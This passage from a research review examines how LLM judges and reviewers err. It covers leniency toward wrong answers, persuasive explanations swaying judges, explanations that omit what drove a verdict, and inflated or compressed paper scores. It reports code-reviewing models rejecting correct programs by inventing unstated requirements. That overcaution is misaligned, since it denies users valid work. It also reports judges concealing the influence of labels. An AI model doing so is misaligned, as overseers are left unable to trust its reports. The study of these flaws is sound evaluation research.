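Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and the ratings were unrelated to how much the technique swayed the judges. The effect seems to depend on whether the text supports the particular answer being judged. Filler had little effect, but mismatched reasoning led the judges to reject more than half of the correct answers. They were evidently grading the explanation as well as the answer, although the prompt asked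 only whether the final answer was correct.

Not all the approvals of wrong answers reflect leniency. When the judges answered the questions themselves, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, so they often had no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 mini, which rejected just 17.7 per cent of the wrong answers even without an explanation, was also marking its own work. A further test on 70 easy questions largely avoids these problems. The judges could answer 93 per cent of them correctly, and they rejected 84 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers when these came alone and 77 per cent when they came with a persuasive explanation. This is the study's best evidence for superficial agreement, since the judges sometimes approved wrong answers to questions they could mostly answer correctly, but the effect is smaller than on the main set.

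The effect was largest in the open models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers was about 20 percentage points lower when the answers came with an explanation. In two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was slightly higher. The researchers ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting, so the results may overstate the problem at higher settings.

They also tried simple warnings in the prompt on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to be conservative worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter compared with explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first raised it by 13 per cent. The benefit varied a lot between judges. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

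### When judges are too strict

Leniency is common in the 2026 measurements but not universal. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges. When the three best judges made errors, 60 to 65 per cent of the time they had accepted a wrong answer. In most of the other cases they had rejected a right one, for instance because a correct solution to a competition problem used unusual notation. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models judge whether responses violated human rights. Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, in Fanar's case by as much as twenty to one. ChatGPT more often wrongly flagged acceptable responses. These comparisons use error counts, not rates, so they also depend on how many violations there were to miss.

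In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters marked the same GPT-4o answers to questions about statutes, and the human raters had the official answers. Both accepted 61.2 per cent of the answers and both rejected 27.1 per cent. The judge alone rejected 10.8 per cent and alone accepted 0.9 per cent. Its TPR is therefore 85 per cent and its TNR about 97 per cent, with a d′ of 2.9 and a c of +0.4. This judge was strict, and far better at telling correct work from incorrect work than the judges of programming feedback. Many of the answers it wrongly rejected seem to have agreed with the facts but been less specific than the official ones. Much of the difference between the judges is probably due to having a correct answer to compare with, which an ordinary reviewer of new work doesn't have.

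Models reviewing code without an answer key can also reject correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases in which models rejected correct programs, and classified the reasons they gave. The models added requirements that nobody had stated, gave too much weight to unusual inputs or rounding, or claimed faults without evidence. This is the opposite error to superficial agreement, since the models had checked the work, or at least appeared to have.

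Since both kinds of error occur, making a judge stricter has limits. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied four judges that decide which answers to reward while another model is being trained. At their default threshold, they accepted 62 to 87 per cent of all answers and 18 to 55 per cent of the wrong ones. To get the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges to accept only 35 per cent of answers, the researchers had to raise the threshold to at least 97 per cent confidence that an answer was right, and to 99.8 per cent for some judges. At that level, most of the answers a judge rejected were ones it had rated as probably correct.

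A limit on approvals can make some rejections of valid work unavoidable. If 60 of 100 pieces are valid and a judge may approve only 35, it has to reject at least 25 valid pieces, even if it can tell valid work from invalid perfectly.

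## When a good result excuses a bad method

A judge may approve bad work because it missed the fault, or because it found the fault but let a good result outweigh it. The second mistake, outcome-based justification, is tempting because results are often evidence about methods. For example, a baker whose loaves always rise probably has a sound recipe. Whether a result is evidence about the method depends on how likely a faulty method would have been to produce it.

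### When a result is evidence about a method

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the method is sound, divided by its probability if the method is faulty. Multiplying the odds that the method is sound by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(result | sound) / P(result | faulty)

Suppose 200 gardening societies test fertilisers. Half use matched plots, and half put the treated plot in more sun. Most of the fertilisers do little, so only 40 of the 100 sound trials report a large gain. Extra sun helps the plants whatever the fertiliser does, so 80 of the 100 faulty trials report one. A large gain is therefore half as likely in a sound trial as in a faulty one, a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Of the 120 trials with a large gain, 40 were sound, so the chance that such a trial was sound is 33 per cent, down from 50 per cent before anyone saw the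 results. The good result is evidence against the method here, because the fault itself produces good results.

Suppose 200 seed merchants each claim to have a procedure for removing weed seeds, and half of the procedures work. An outside laboratory tests a batch from each merchant. It finds clean seed from 90 of the 100 working procedures and from 5 of the others, whose batches happened to be clean already. A working procedure is therefore 18 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't work, and a procedure that passes has about a 95 per cent chance of working. A second clean batch would multiply the odds by 18 again, but only if one lucky batch didn't make another more likely. If a merchant's supplier always delivers clean seed, repeating the test adds almost no evidence about the procedure.

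The result is good evidence in the second case because someone independent checked it and a useless procedure would rarely have produced it. Often neither is true of a result in a manuscript. In the oxygen-17 case, for example, the chemists supplied both the method and the measurements, so a measurement error could have made a column that separated almost nothing look successful.

A good result can count as evidence that the method was sound only while the reviewer merely suspects a fault. Once the reviewer knows that the treated plot got more sun, the odds that the comparison was fair are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

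### Outcome bias in people

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions after learning the outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students read either that the operation had succeeded or that the man had died, and then evaluated the decision.

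Participants in experiments rated the same decisions more highly when the outcome was good. When the decisions were gambles, they also rated the gambler's thinking more highly if the option he had turned down would have paid badly. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings generally said no.

Baron and Hershey made sure the students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the students could learn nothing new about the quality of his decision from the patient's death. If they had been judging a real doctor whose notes nobody had seen, they could reasonably have taken a death as a sign that he had overlooked something.

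Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, found a similar effect among expert reviewers. They fabricated a report of a clinical trial in two versions. The treatment made a difference in one but not in the other. The versions were otherwise almost identical and contained the same deliberate errors. Two orthopaedics journals sent each of 238 reviewers one version at random, and 210 returned a review.

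| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Planted errors found, average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The recommendations are the weakest evidence of bias, because a reviewer might reasonably think that a treatment that works is more useful to readers. This preference can't explain why reviewers scored the same methods higher when the result was positive, or why they found only half as many errors. The error counts suggest that the two parts of positive input bias can be connected, since a reviewer who likes the result may check the work less carefully.

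### Right answers with broken reasoning

For language models, the most direct test uses problems whose answers are easy to check. *Justice or Prejudice?* introduced one in 2024 as part of CALM, its set of twelve tests for biases in judging. In the paper's example, two answers correctly conclude that 3.8 is larger than 3.11. One argues that 0.8 is greater than 0.11. The other argues that 3.8 has fewer digits, a false rule that would also make 3.1 larger than 3.11. A judge shows fallacy oversight if it ignores the false rule because the conclusion is correct.

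The test used 500 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one clearer than the other. It then rewrote the clearer answer to make the reasoning chaotic while keeping the final result. Each judge compared the original pair, and then compared the rewritten answer with the less clear original. A judge that takes the reasoning into account should switch to the less clear original, which is now the better of the two.

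CALM scores this test by its robustness rate, RR:

RR = unchanged verdicts / all items

The verdict should change in this test, so a changed verdict counts as correct, even though a high RR is usually a good sign. The six 2024 judges changed their verdicts on 91.7 to 98.5 per cent of the items.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reran the test in October 2026 on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Judges sometimes change a verdict by chance, so the rerun also sent each original prompt twice and recorded CR, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The share of broken answers a judge overlooked beyond chance is then RR + CR − 1. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, RR was 0.11 and CR 0.99, which gives 0.10. These are the results for the LLM judges:

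| Judge | Verdicts changed, as they should be | Flaws overlooked per 100, beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 10 | 7 to 13 |

The typed decision models overlooked between 1 and 12 flaws per 100. The study reports a bias only when a model's whole interval lies above 5 per 100, which was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 3.8 Flash and one typed decision model, Clef Flash. GPT-4o, from 2024, overlooked fewer flaws than any of the five LLM judges from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than in the original test, where it changed 91.7 per cent of its verdicts. The rerun shuffled the order of the answers and reduced the randomness of the judge's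 replies, and the model offered under that name may also have changed, but none of this clearly explains such a large gap.

Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. If a judge preferred the less clear answer from the start and still chose it after the clearer one was broken, its final choice was right, but the test counts the unchanged verdict as an oversight. Across the rerun's questions of this type, GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the less clear original about 6 per cent of the time, which could account for most of the 8 per cent of verdicts it left unchanged.

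These low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the broken answers are often absurd. One solution to a problem about the price of a pen invokes unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge can reject that for its style without following the logic. Judges may be doing so, since in the same study, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, with its content meant to stay the same, cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99 to 42 per cent. The judges also always had a coherent answer to compare with the broken one, whereas someone reviewing a single report does not. The test shows that current judges seldom let a right answer excuse obvious nonsense, but it provides little evidence about how they treat a plausible argument with one bad step.

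### Proofs that reach the right answer

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because an invalid proof can look like competent work. Suppose a and b are non-negative numbers that add up to 2, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of a² + b². A student tries a = b = 1 and answers 2, which is correct, but the student has tried only one case. The same shortcut also gives 2 for √a + √b, but the smallest value of that expression is about 1.41, when one number is 0 and the other is 2.

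Sheng, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. They turned inequality proofs into problems with a checkable answer and gave them to 29 models. One model judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked the steps for a common flaw, such as generalising from a few special cases. When the steps also had to be sound, even leading models such as OpenAI's o1 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems. Scores were as much as 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the final answer counted.

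Those judges knew which flaws to look for. Graders with a more general task did worse in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck, Baltadzhiev and colleagues, 2025), in which human experts and two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, marked models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Both model graders gave points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning and inflated scores by a factor of up to 20. The factor is so large partly because most of the solvers had earned less than 5 per cent of the marks from the experts.

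Many olympiad problems state the theorem to be proved, so a valid proof and an invalid one end with the same true sentence. Reaching that sentence is no evidence that the argument is valid (the likelihood ratio is 1), even if a grader gives credit for it. *Proof or Bluff?* doesn't show that the model graders gave credit for the conclusion, and they may just have missed the gaps in the proofs.

Graders improved within the year. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang, Nguyen and colleagues report that graders built on Gemini agreed well with human experts on olympiad proofs. They measured agreement by correlation, which doesn't rule out leniency, because a grader that gave every proof one mark more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

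### Fluent reasoning for a wrong answer

Conversely, persuasive reasoning can make a judge accept a wrong result. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges mark answers to factual and mathematical questions. Each judge marked the answers once without and once with the answering model's step-by-step reasoning.

In one example, the answering model, Qwen3-8B, had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, built a coherent story from that error and gave the wrong name. Weaker judges that read the story tended to accept it.

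On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 23.2 per cent of the time. Tu and colleagues report the judges' mistakes as shares of all answers. Converting them to shares of the right and of the wrong answers gives these rates, without and with the reasoning:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 97% | 23% → 8% |
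| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 14% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 81% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 70% → 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 55% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 71% → 92% |

The reasoning made the three weaker judges at the top of the table much more lenient. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more wrong answers after reading it, but they also rejected more right ones. Under the bell-curve model of signal detection, discrimination (d′) fell from about 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek and from 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude. Their overall accuracy rose mainly because most of the answers were wrong, so a stricter threshold helped. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made either the weak or the strong judges clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

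Even the strong judges became more lenient when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer.

When most answers are right, greater leniency can look like better judgement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the model's accuracy as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent, but it also raised the number of wrong answers the model accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

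In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues left the answers unchanged but inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With these at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 61 per cent of the answers instead of 91 per cent, and GPT-4o accepted 18.4 per cent instead of 48.6. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4 to 1 per cent, although 44.8 per cent of the answers in this experiment were correct. The sentences generally had a smaller effect when placed at the end. False sentences usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them did not always lower it more.

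A judge that doesn't know who appeared in a music video can reasonably rely on the reasoning it is shown, because it has little else to go on and good reasoning makes a right answer more likely. Bad reasoning is weaker evidence of a wrong answer, because a model can recall a fact correctly and then justify it badly. The judges also had to give a verdict without first working through the question, so the results may understate what they could do with more time.

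### Reasons written after the verdict

A verdict alone doesn't show whether a judge checked the method or was impressed by the result, so people look to the judge's written explanation. Two studies tested whether such explanations reveal what influenced the verdict. They used labels instead of reported results, because a label can be changed without changing the work.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of long answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled the texts with a source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025). Both judges preferred texts dated 2025 over those dated 1950. They also favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown sources.

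The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations and instead attributed the choice to qualities of the text, which had not changed. A judge could reasonably distrust an answer from 1950, since its facts may be out of date, but the explanation should then mention the date. A reader who sees only praise for clarity and depth can't tell that the date played a part.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined the explanations more closely, using five small open models as judges. In most of their experiments, one language model had written both summaries of a document, so the two said the same thing in different words. The judges compared them under five conditions:

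- with no labels
- with labels saying whether a language model or an older, extractive program had written each summary
- with those labels swapped
- with an impressive but uninformative badge
- with swapped labels first, followed by the true ones

In the last condition, the judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts once they saw the true labels, even though the summaries they compared had the same content. This figure probably overstates the influence of the labels. The judges almost never called a tie under the ordinary prompt, even without labels, so many of their first choices must have been close to arbitrary. No condition asked them again with the labels unchanged, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

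All the movement in the verdicts went toward the favoured summary when the labels were true, but almost none did when they were swapped. If the judges only preferred one kind of author, both sets of labels should have moved their verdicts. The measure records only the direction of the movement, so even a very small shift can get the maximum score.

Tapwal and colleagues then took cases in which swapped labels left the verdict unchanged and compared the explanations with those written without labels. They found substantial rewriting, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of this effect is doubtful, because a distance of 0.5 already means no measurable similarity under the paper's formula, and anything higher is implausible for two defences of the same verdict. They found less evidence that the explanations had adopted the labels. Mistral-7B's explanations matched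 the label in about 43 per cent of cases, Llama-3.1-8B's in 25 to 35 per cent, and those of the other three judges in 10 per cent or less.

Changes in style gave clearer results. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30 to 55 per cent of the explanations under the ordinary prompt used language that fitted the padding. When they made its tone more assertive, 48 to 67 per cent of the explanations used language that fitted the tone. A judge can favour a summary for its length and then praise it for its detail. That would seem a good reason to anyone who hadn't seen the shorter version.

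The format of the replies helps explain how this happens. The ordinary prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. A language model writes in order, so the explanation can't have shaped the verdict and is instead written to fit it. Putting the explanation first allows the reasons to influence the verdict, but a label or a reported result can shape those reasons too.

A long rationale is therefore evidence of scrutiny only if a judge that hadn't checked the work would have been unlikely to write it. Models easily produce general praise for careful controls or established techniques, and Gemini's approval of the oxygen-17 experiment contained plenty of it. A specific claim that the reader can verify, such as a calculation showing that the apparatus is too small, is better evidence. But it supports only the step it concerns, and someone still has to verify it.

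## How models score research papers compared with people

A research paper has no answer key, so researchers usually test a model as a reviewer by comparing its score with the scores people gave the same paper. Most comparisons use papers from two machine-learning conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), because many of their reviews are public on the website OpenReview. ICLR reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, where 5 means slightly below the acceptance threshold and 6 or higher favours acceptance.

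Models usually score papers higher than people do. This could be because they have a low threshold or because they barely distinguish good papers from bad ones.

### How score compression can look like generosity

Suppose a model's scores rise in a straight line with those of human reviewers:

model score = model average + slope × (human score − human average)

If both averages are 5.5 and the slope is 1, the model matches the reviewers on every paper. If the slope is 0.2, a paper that reviewers scored 3 gets 5.5 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 5.0 from the model, and a paper they scored 8 gets 6.0. The model's score is two points too high for the first paper and two points too low for the second. Someone who checked only the weak papers would call the model lenient, although its average is the same as the reviewers'.

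The choice of papers matters for the same reason. This model would look generous on a weaker batch, averaging 5.3 against a human average of 4.5, and harsh on a stronger batch, averaging 5.7 against a human average of 6.5.

A raised average is a different fault from a low slope. A model with a slope of 1 that added two points to every score would have a low threshold but good discrimination. It would still rank the papers in the same order as people do, and an editor could correct its scores by subtracting two points. Subtracting a constant would not correct a model with a slope near zero, because its scores barely change as human scores rise.

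The slope depends on two things, the correlation r between the two sets of scores and how widely each set is spread:

slope = r × (spread of model scores / spread of human scores)

If the correlation r is high and the only problem is a small spread, the model ranks papers well but uses a narrow part of the scale, and stretching its scores would help. If r is near zero, the scores contain almost no information about which papers people preferred. A comparison therefore needs to report the correlation and the spread as well as the two averages.

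### Models that approve nearly every paper

*All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) reports the most lopsided approval rates. The study had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each approved more than 98 per cent. The rates for o3 and GPT-5 were close to the human rate of about 67 per cent.

A model could match the human acceptance rate and still approve the wrong papers. Verma and Landrum report that all six models did extremely poorly on accuracy, precision (the share of approved papers that deserved approval) and recall (the share of deserving papers that were approved). If people accept 67 of 100 papers, a model that accepts 67 at random would agree with them on about 56 of the 100, and a model that accepts every paper would agree with them on 67.

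The poor recall figures presumably measure recall on rejections, or average it over both verdicts. Recall usually means the true positive rate, which would be high for a model that approves 98 per cent of all papers, because it must approve at least 97 per cent of the acceptable ones.

Verma and Landrum also gave the models a psychological questionnaire about personal values. All six models scored higher on concern for others and openness to change than on tradition, security, power and achievement. Verma and Landrum argue that these values poorly match those behind peer review. But o3 and GPT-5 had the same general profile as the models that approved nearly everything, so the profile can't explain why approval rates differed so much between models.

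Approval rates also can't show whether a model's scores are higher on average or squeezed into a narrow range. A model could approve every paper by adding several points to each score, or by giving every paper a score just above the threshold.

In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) used ChatPDF, a service that ran on GPT-4o-family models, to generate 81,850 scored reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. To imitate an honest but lazy reviewer, they uploaded each paper with a short prompt that included the conference's general guidelines. They also used a positive and a negative version of the prompt, each of which differed from the neutral one by a single word that appeared twice.

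Only 35 of about 27,000 reviews from the neutral prompt gave a 5. Apart from a few without a readable score, the rest gave a 6 or higher, most often an 8. The positive prompt produced almost only 8s and 9s, while the negative prompt produced only scores below the acceptance threshold, mostly 4s. Changing one word of the prompt could therefore turn an almost certain acceptance into a certain rejection, regardless of the paper.

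Demetrio and colleagues conclude that the neutral scores matched the conference's decisions only for accepted papers. A model that approves every paper will match every acceptance and miss every rejection. ICLR accepted about 40 per cent of the papers it decided on up to 2025, according to the counts in *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), so such a model would match its decisions about 40 per cent of the time.

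### How far the averages rise

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) report that nine open-weight models scored research papers 3 to 5 points higher than people did. They gave the models the full text of papers from OpenReview and compared the models' scores with the median human score. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98.

The paper's own error figures show that average inflation was smaller than the 3 to 5 points claimed. A model's average inflation can't exceed its mean absolute error, which ignores whether scores were too high or too low. That error ranged from 2.1 points for gpt-oss-120b to 3.4 for Llama 3.3 70B. Inflation of 3 to 5 points may fairly describe some weaker papers, but not the whole set.

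The models' errors averaged about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people scored 3 or less, and about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers that people scored 7 or more. Akella and colleagues interpret this pattern as sycophancy, but a model that gave every paper an 8 would also produce it. Its score would be off by 5.5 points for a paper that people scored 2.5, and by 0.5 for one they scored 7.5. The models' average scores are clearly higher than people's, and the pattern of errors suggests that their scores are also compressed into a narrower range.

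PRAIB separates the two faults better because it reports how often each model gave each score. Żurawicki and colleagues had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025, producing 11,000 reviews. One of the models, OpenReviewer, is a small Llama model that its developers had trained on real reviews. Each model worked with a longer and a shorter prompt. These averages, with standard deviations in brackets, follow from the published distributions:

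| Reviewer | Longer prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 (1.6) | |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 (1.6) | 5.7 (1.6) |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 (1.5) | 6.1 (1.3) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.5 (1.1) | 7.5 (0.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 (2.2) | 8.0 (0.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 (1.5) | 8.2 (0.9) |

Comparisons between model and human scores are approximate, partly because NeurIPS moved to a six-point scale in 2025. Even so, the differences between models are large. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave 93 per cent of papers an 8, so its scores were high on average and nearly all the same. GPT-5 and OpenReviewer gave scores similar to people's.

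A wide spread of scores is not evidence of good judgement. With the longer prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave 59 per cent of papers an 8 and 15 per cent a 2. Its scores were more spread out than people's, but it agreed with the human reviewers less than any other model did.

For most models, the wording of the prompt affected scores more than the papers did. When Żurawicki and colleagues compared each model's scores under the two prompts, only GPT-5's scores agreed to a meaningful degree. For the other models, agreement was around zero or below, so their scores are of little use unless the reader knows which prompt was used.

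### One model, two different averages

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) compared human and model scores on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The researchers collected the papers as first submitted, before they were revised in response to reviews. Otherwise, a model could have good reason to score a paper higher than the reviewers did, because it would be reading an improved version.

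The prompts included the conference's guidelines and criteria. The models wrote each part of the review separately, using the earlier parts as input for the later ones, and could not search the web. People gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL each averaged 7.9.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference | Correlation with human scores |
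|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL show both faults in an extreme form, since they gave nearly every paper an 8. GPT-5 scored papers about 2.5 points too high, but its scores still contained useful information. The spread was about 1.25 points for the human averages and about 1.0 for GPT-5's scores, so the slope of GPT-5's scores against the human averages was roughly 0.62 × 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.5.

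The conference based its decisions partly on the human reviewers' scores, so accepted papers would average somewhat higher human scores than rejected ones even if those scores were mostly luck. The gap between the two averages is therefore not an independent benchmark.

The models' reviews were also worded more positively than people's. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, 21 of Qwen's and 16 of GPT-5's, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. Fichtl and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews of 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. That part of the study can't show whether the models' scores were higher on average or fell in a narrower range than people's, because the journal's reviewers don't give scores and it publishes reviews only for papers it accepts.

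*Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper that argues against automating peer review, also compared human and model reviews of ICLR 2026 papers. It reports that AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different papers. Compression would produce too much agreement across papers.

PRAIB and the August comparison used the same version of GPT-5, but its average score was almost equal to people's in PRAIB and 2.5 points higher in the August comparison. This is partly because people scored the ICLR 2026 papers in the August comparison about a point lower than those in PRAIB. With a slope of 0.5, GPT-5's scores would fall by only about half a point, which would widen the gap by the other half. But GPT-5 scored these papers higher than those in PRAIB, so most of the difference must have another cause. The prompts and the part-by-part procedure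 are plausible causes.

### Models that scored lower than people

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues found no general inflation. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, published in 2025, they compared people with three models on 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024. Half the papers had been accepted. These are the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

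| Reviewer | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.70 (1.33) | 5.42 (0.97) |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 (0.83) | 5.50 (0.83) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 (0.87) | 4.87 (1.17) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (1.11) | 4.88 (1.01) |

GPT-4o mini's average scores were close to people's, and both Gemini models gave lower scores than people did. The prompt probably contributed to this, since it told the models to act as rigorous reviewers, to apply an acceptance rate in line with the conference's, and to reject any paper that was unsound, poorly presented or unoriginal.

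People's scores were more spread out than the models' at ICLR, but at NeurIPS both Gemini models had a wider spread than people. Bonifazi and colleagues' conclusion that people's scores were more spread out therefore doesn't hold for the Gemini models at NeurIPS. The human score for each paper is an average across several reviewers, which reduces the spread, so individual reviewers' scores must have varied more than the table shows.

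The models were also worse at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Human scores differed significantly between the two groups in all eight combinations of conference and year, while the models' scores differed significantly in only 9 of 24 tests. Each test had just 25 papers per group, so it could easily have missed a small difference. GPT-4o mini is still the clearest case of compression without a raised average. It would have overrated weak papers and underrated strong ones, and neither error would have been visible in its average score.

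Some newer models give papers lower scores than people do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models gave higher scores than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B's were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher. But GPT-5.4 scored about half a point lower than people on both sets of ICLR papers, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lower on all three sets.

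The mix of papers may explain part of GPT-5.4's apparent strictness. Li and colleagues drew equal numbers of ICLR 2025 papers from four groups, three of which contained only accepted papers. On such a strong sample, even a model that keeps its scores close to the usual human average would look harsh.

### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | Models | Average above people's? | Compression? |
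|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and colleagues | GPT-4o family | Yes | Probably |
| Akella and colleagues | Nine open-weight models | Yes | Probably |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL | Yes | Yes |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | Yes | Partial |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 | Yes | Yes, with the shorter prompt |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | GPT-5, OpenReviewer | Slightly | Little sign |
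| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | No, at ICLR | Cannot tell |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | No | Yes |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | Two Gemini models | No | At ICLR |
| Verma and Landrum | Four models approving over 98% | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The strongest evidence of near-universal approval concerns older models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini, and Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and even GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI's newer models seem stricter in these studies, but the studies used different papers and prompts, so they don't establish a trend. A newer model also isn't necessarily strict, since Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, was among the most generous models in both PRAIB and the comparison by Li and colleagues.

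### Noise in the human scores

Human scores are an unsteady standard. PRAIB measures reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Human reviewers reached 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS, far below the 0.667 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliable ratings. Akella and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers of the same paper typically differed by 1.0 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

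Adding GPT-5 to the human panel raised alpha slightly, to 0.36 at ICLR and 0.26 at NeurIPS, while adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered it to 0.14 and 0.12. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another, though they agreed little. Some of the older papers and their public reviews may have been in GPT-5's training data, but its agreement with reviewers held up on the 2025 papers, which are less likely to have been included.

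Averaging several reviewers removes some of the noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of an average of k reviewers is:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For four ICLR reviewers, this gives 4 × 0.34 / (1 + 3 × 0.34), or about 0.67. For four NeurIPS reviewers, it gives 0.56.

Noise in human reviews makes any model's scores look more compressed than they are. Some papers with very low human scores were unlucky in their reviewers, and a perfect judge would score those higher, so even a perfect judge would have a slope of only about 0.67 against ICLR average scores. GPT-5's slope of about 0.5 on the ICLR 2026 papers is less of a failing than it seems, but noise can't explain slopes near zero.

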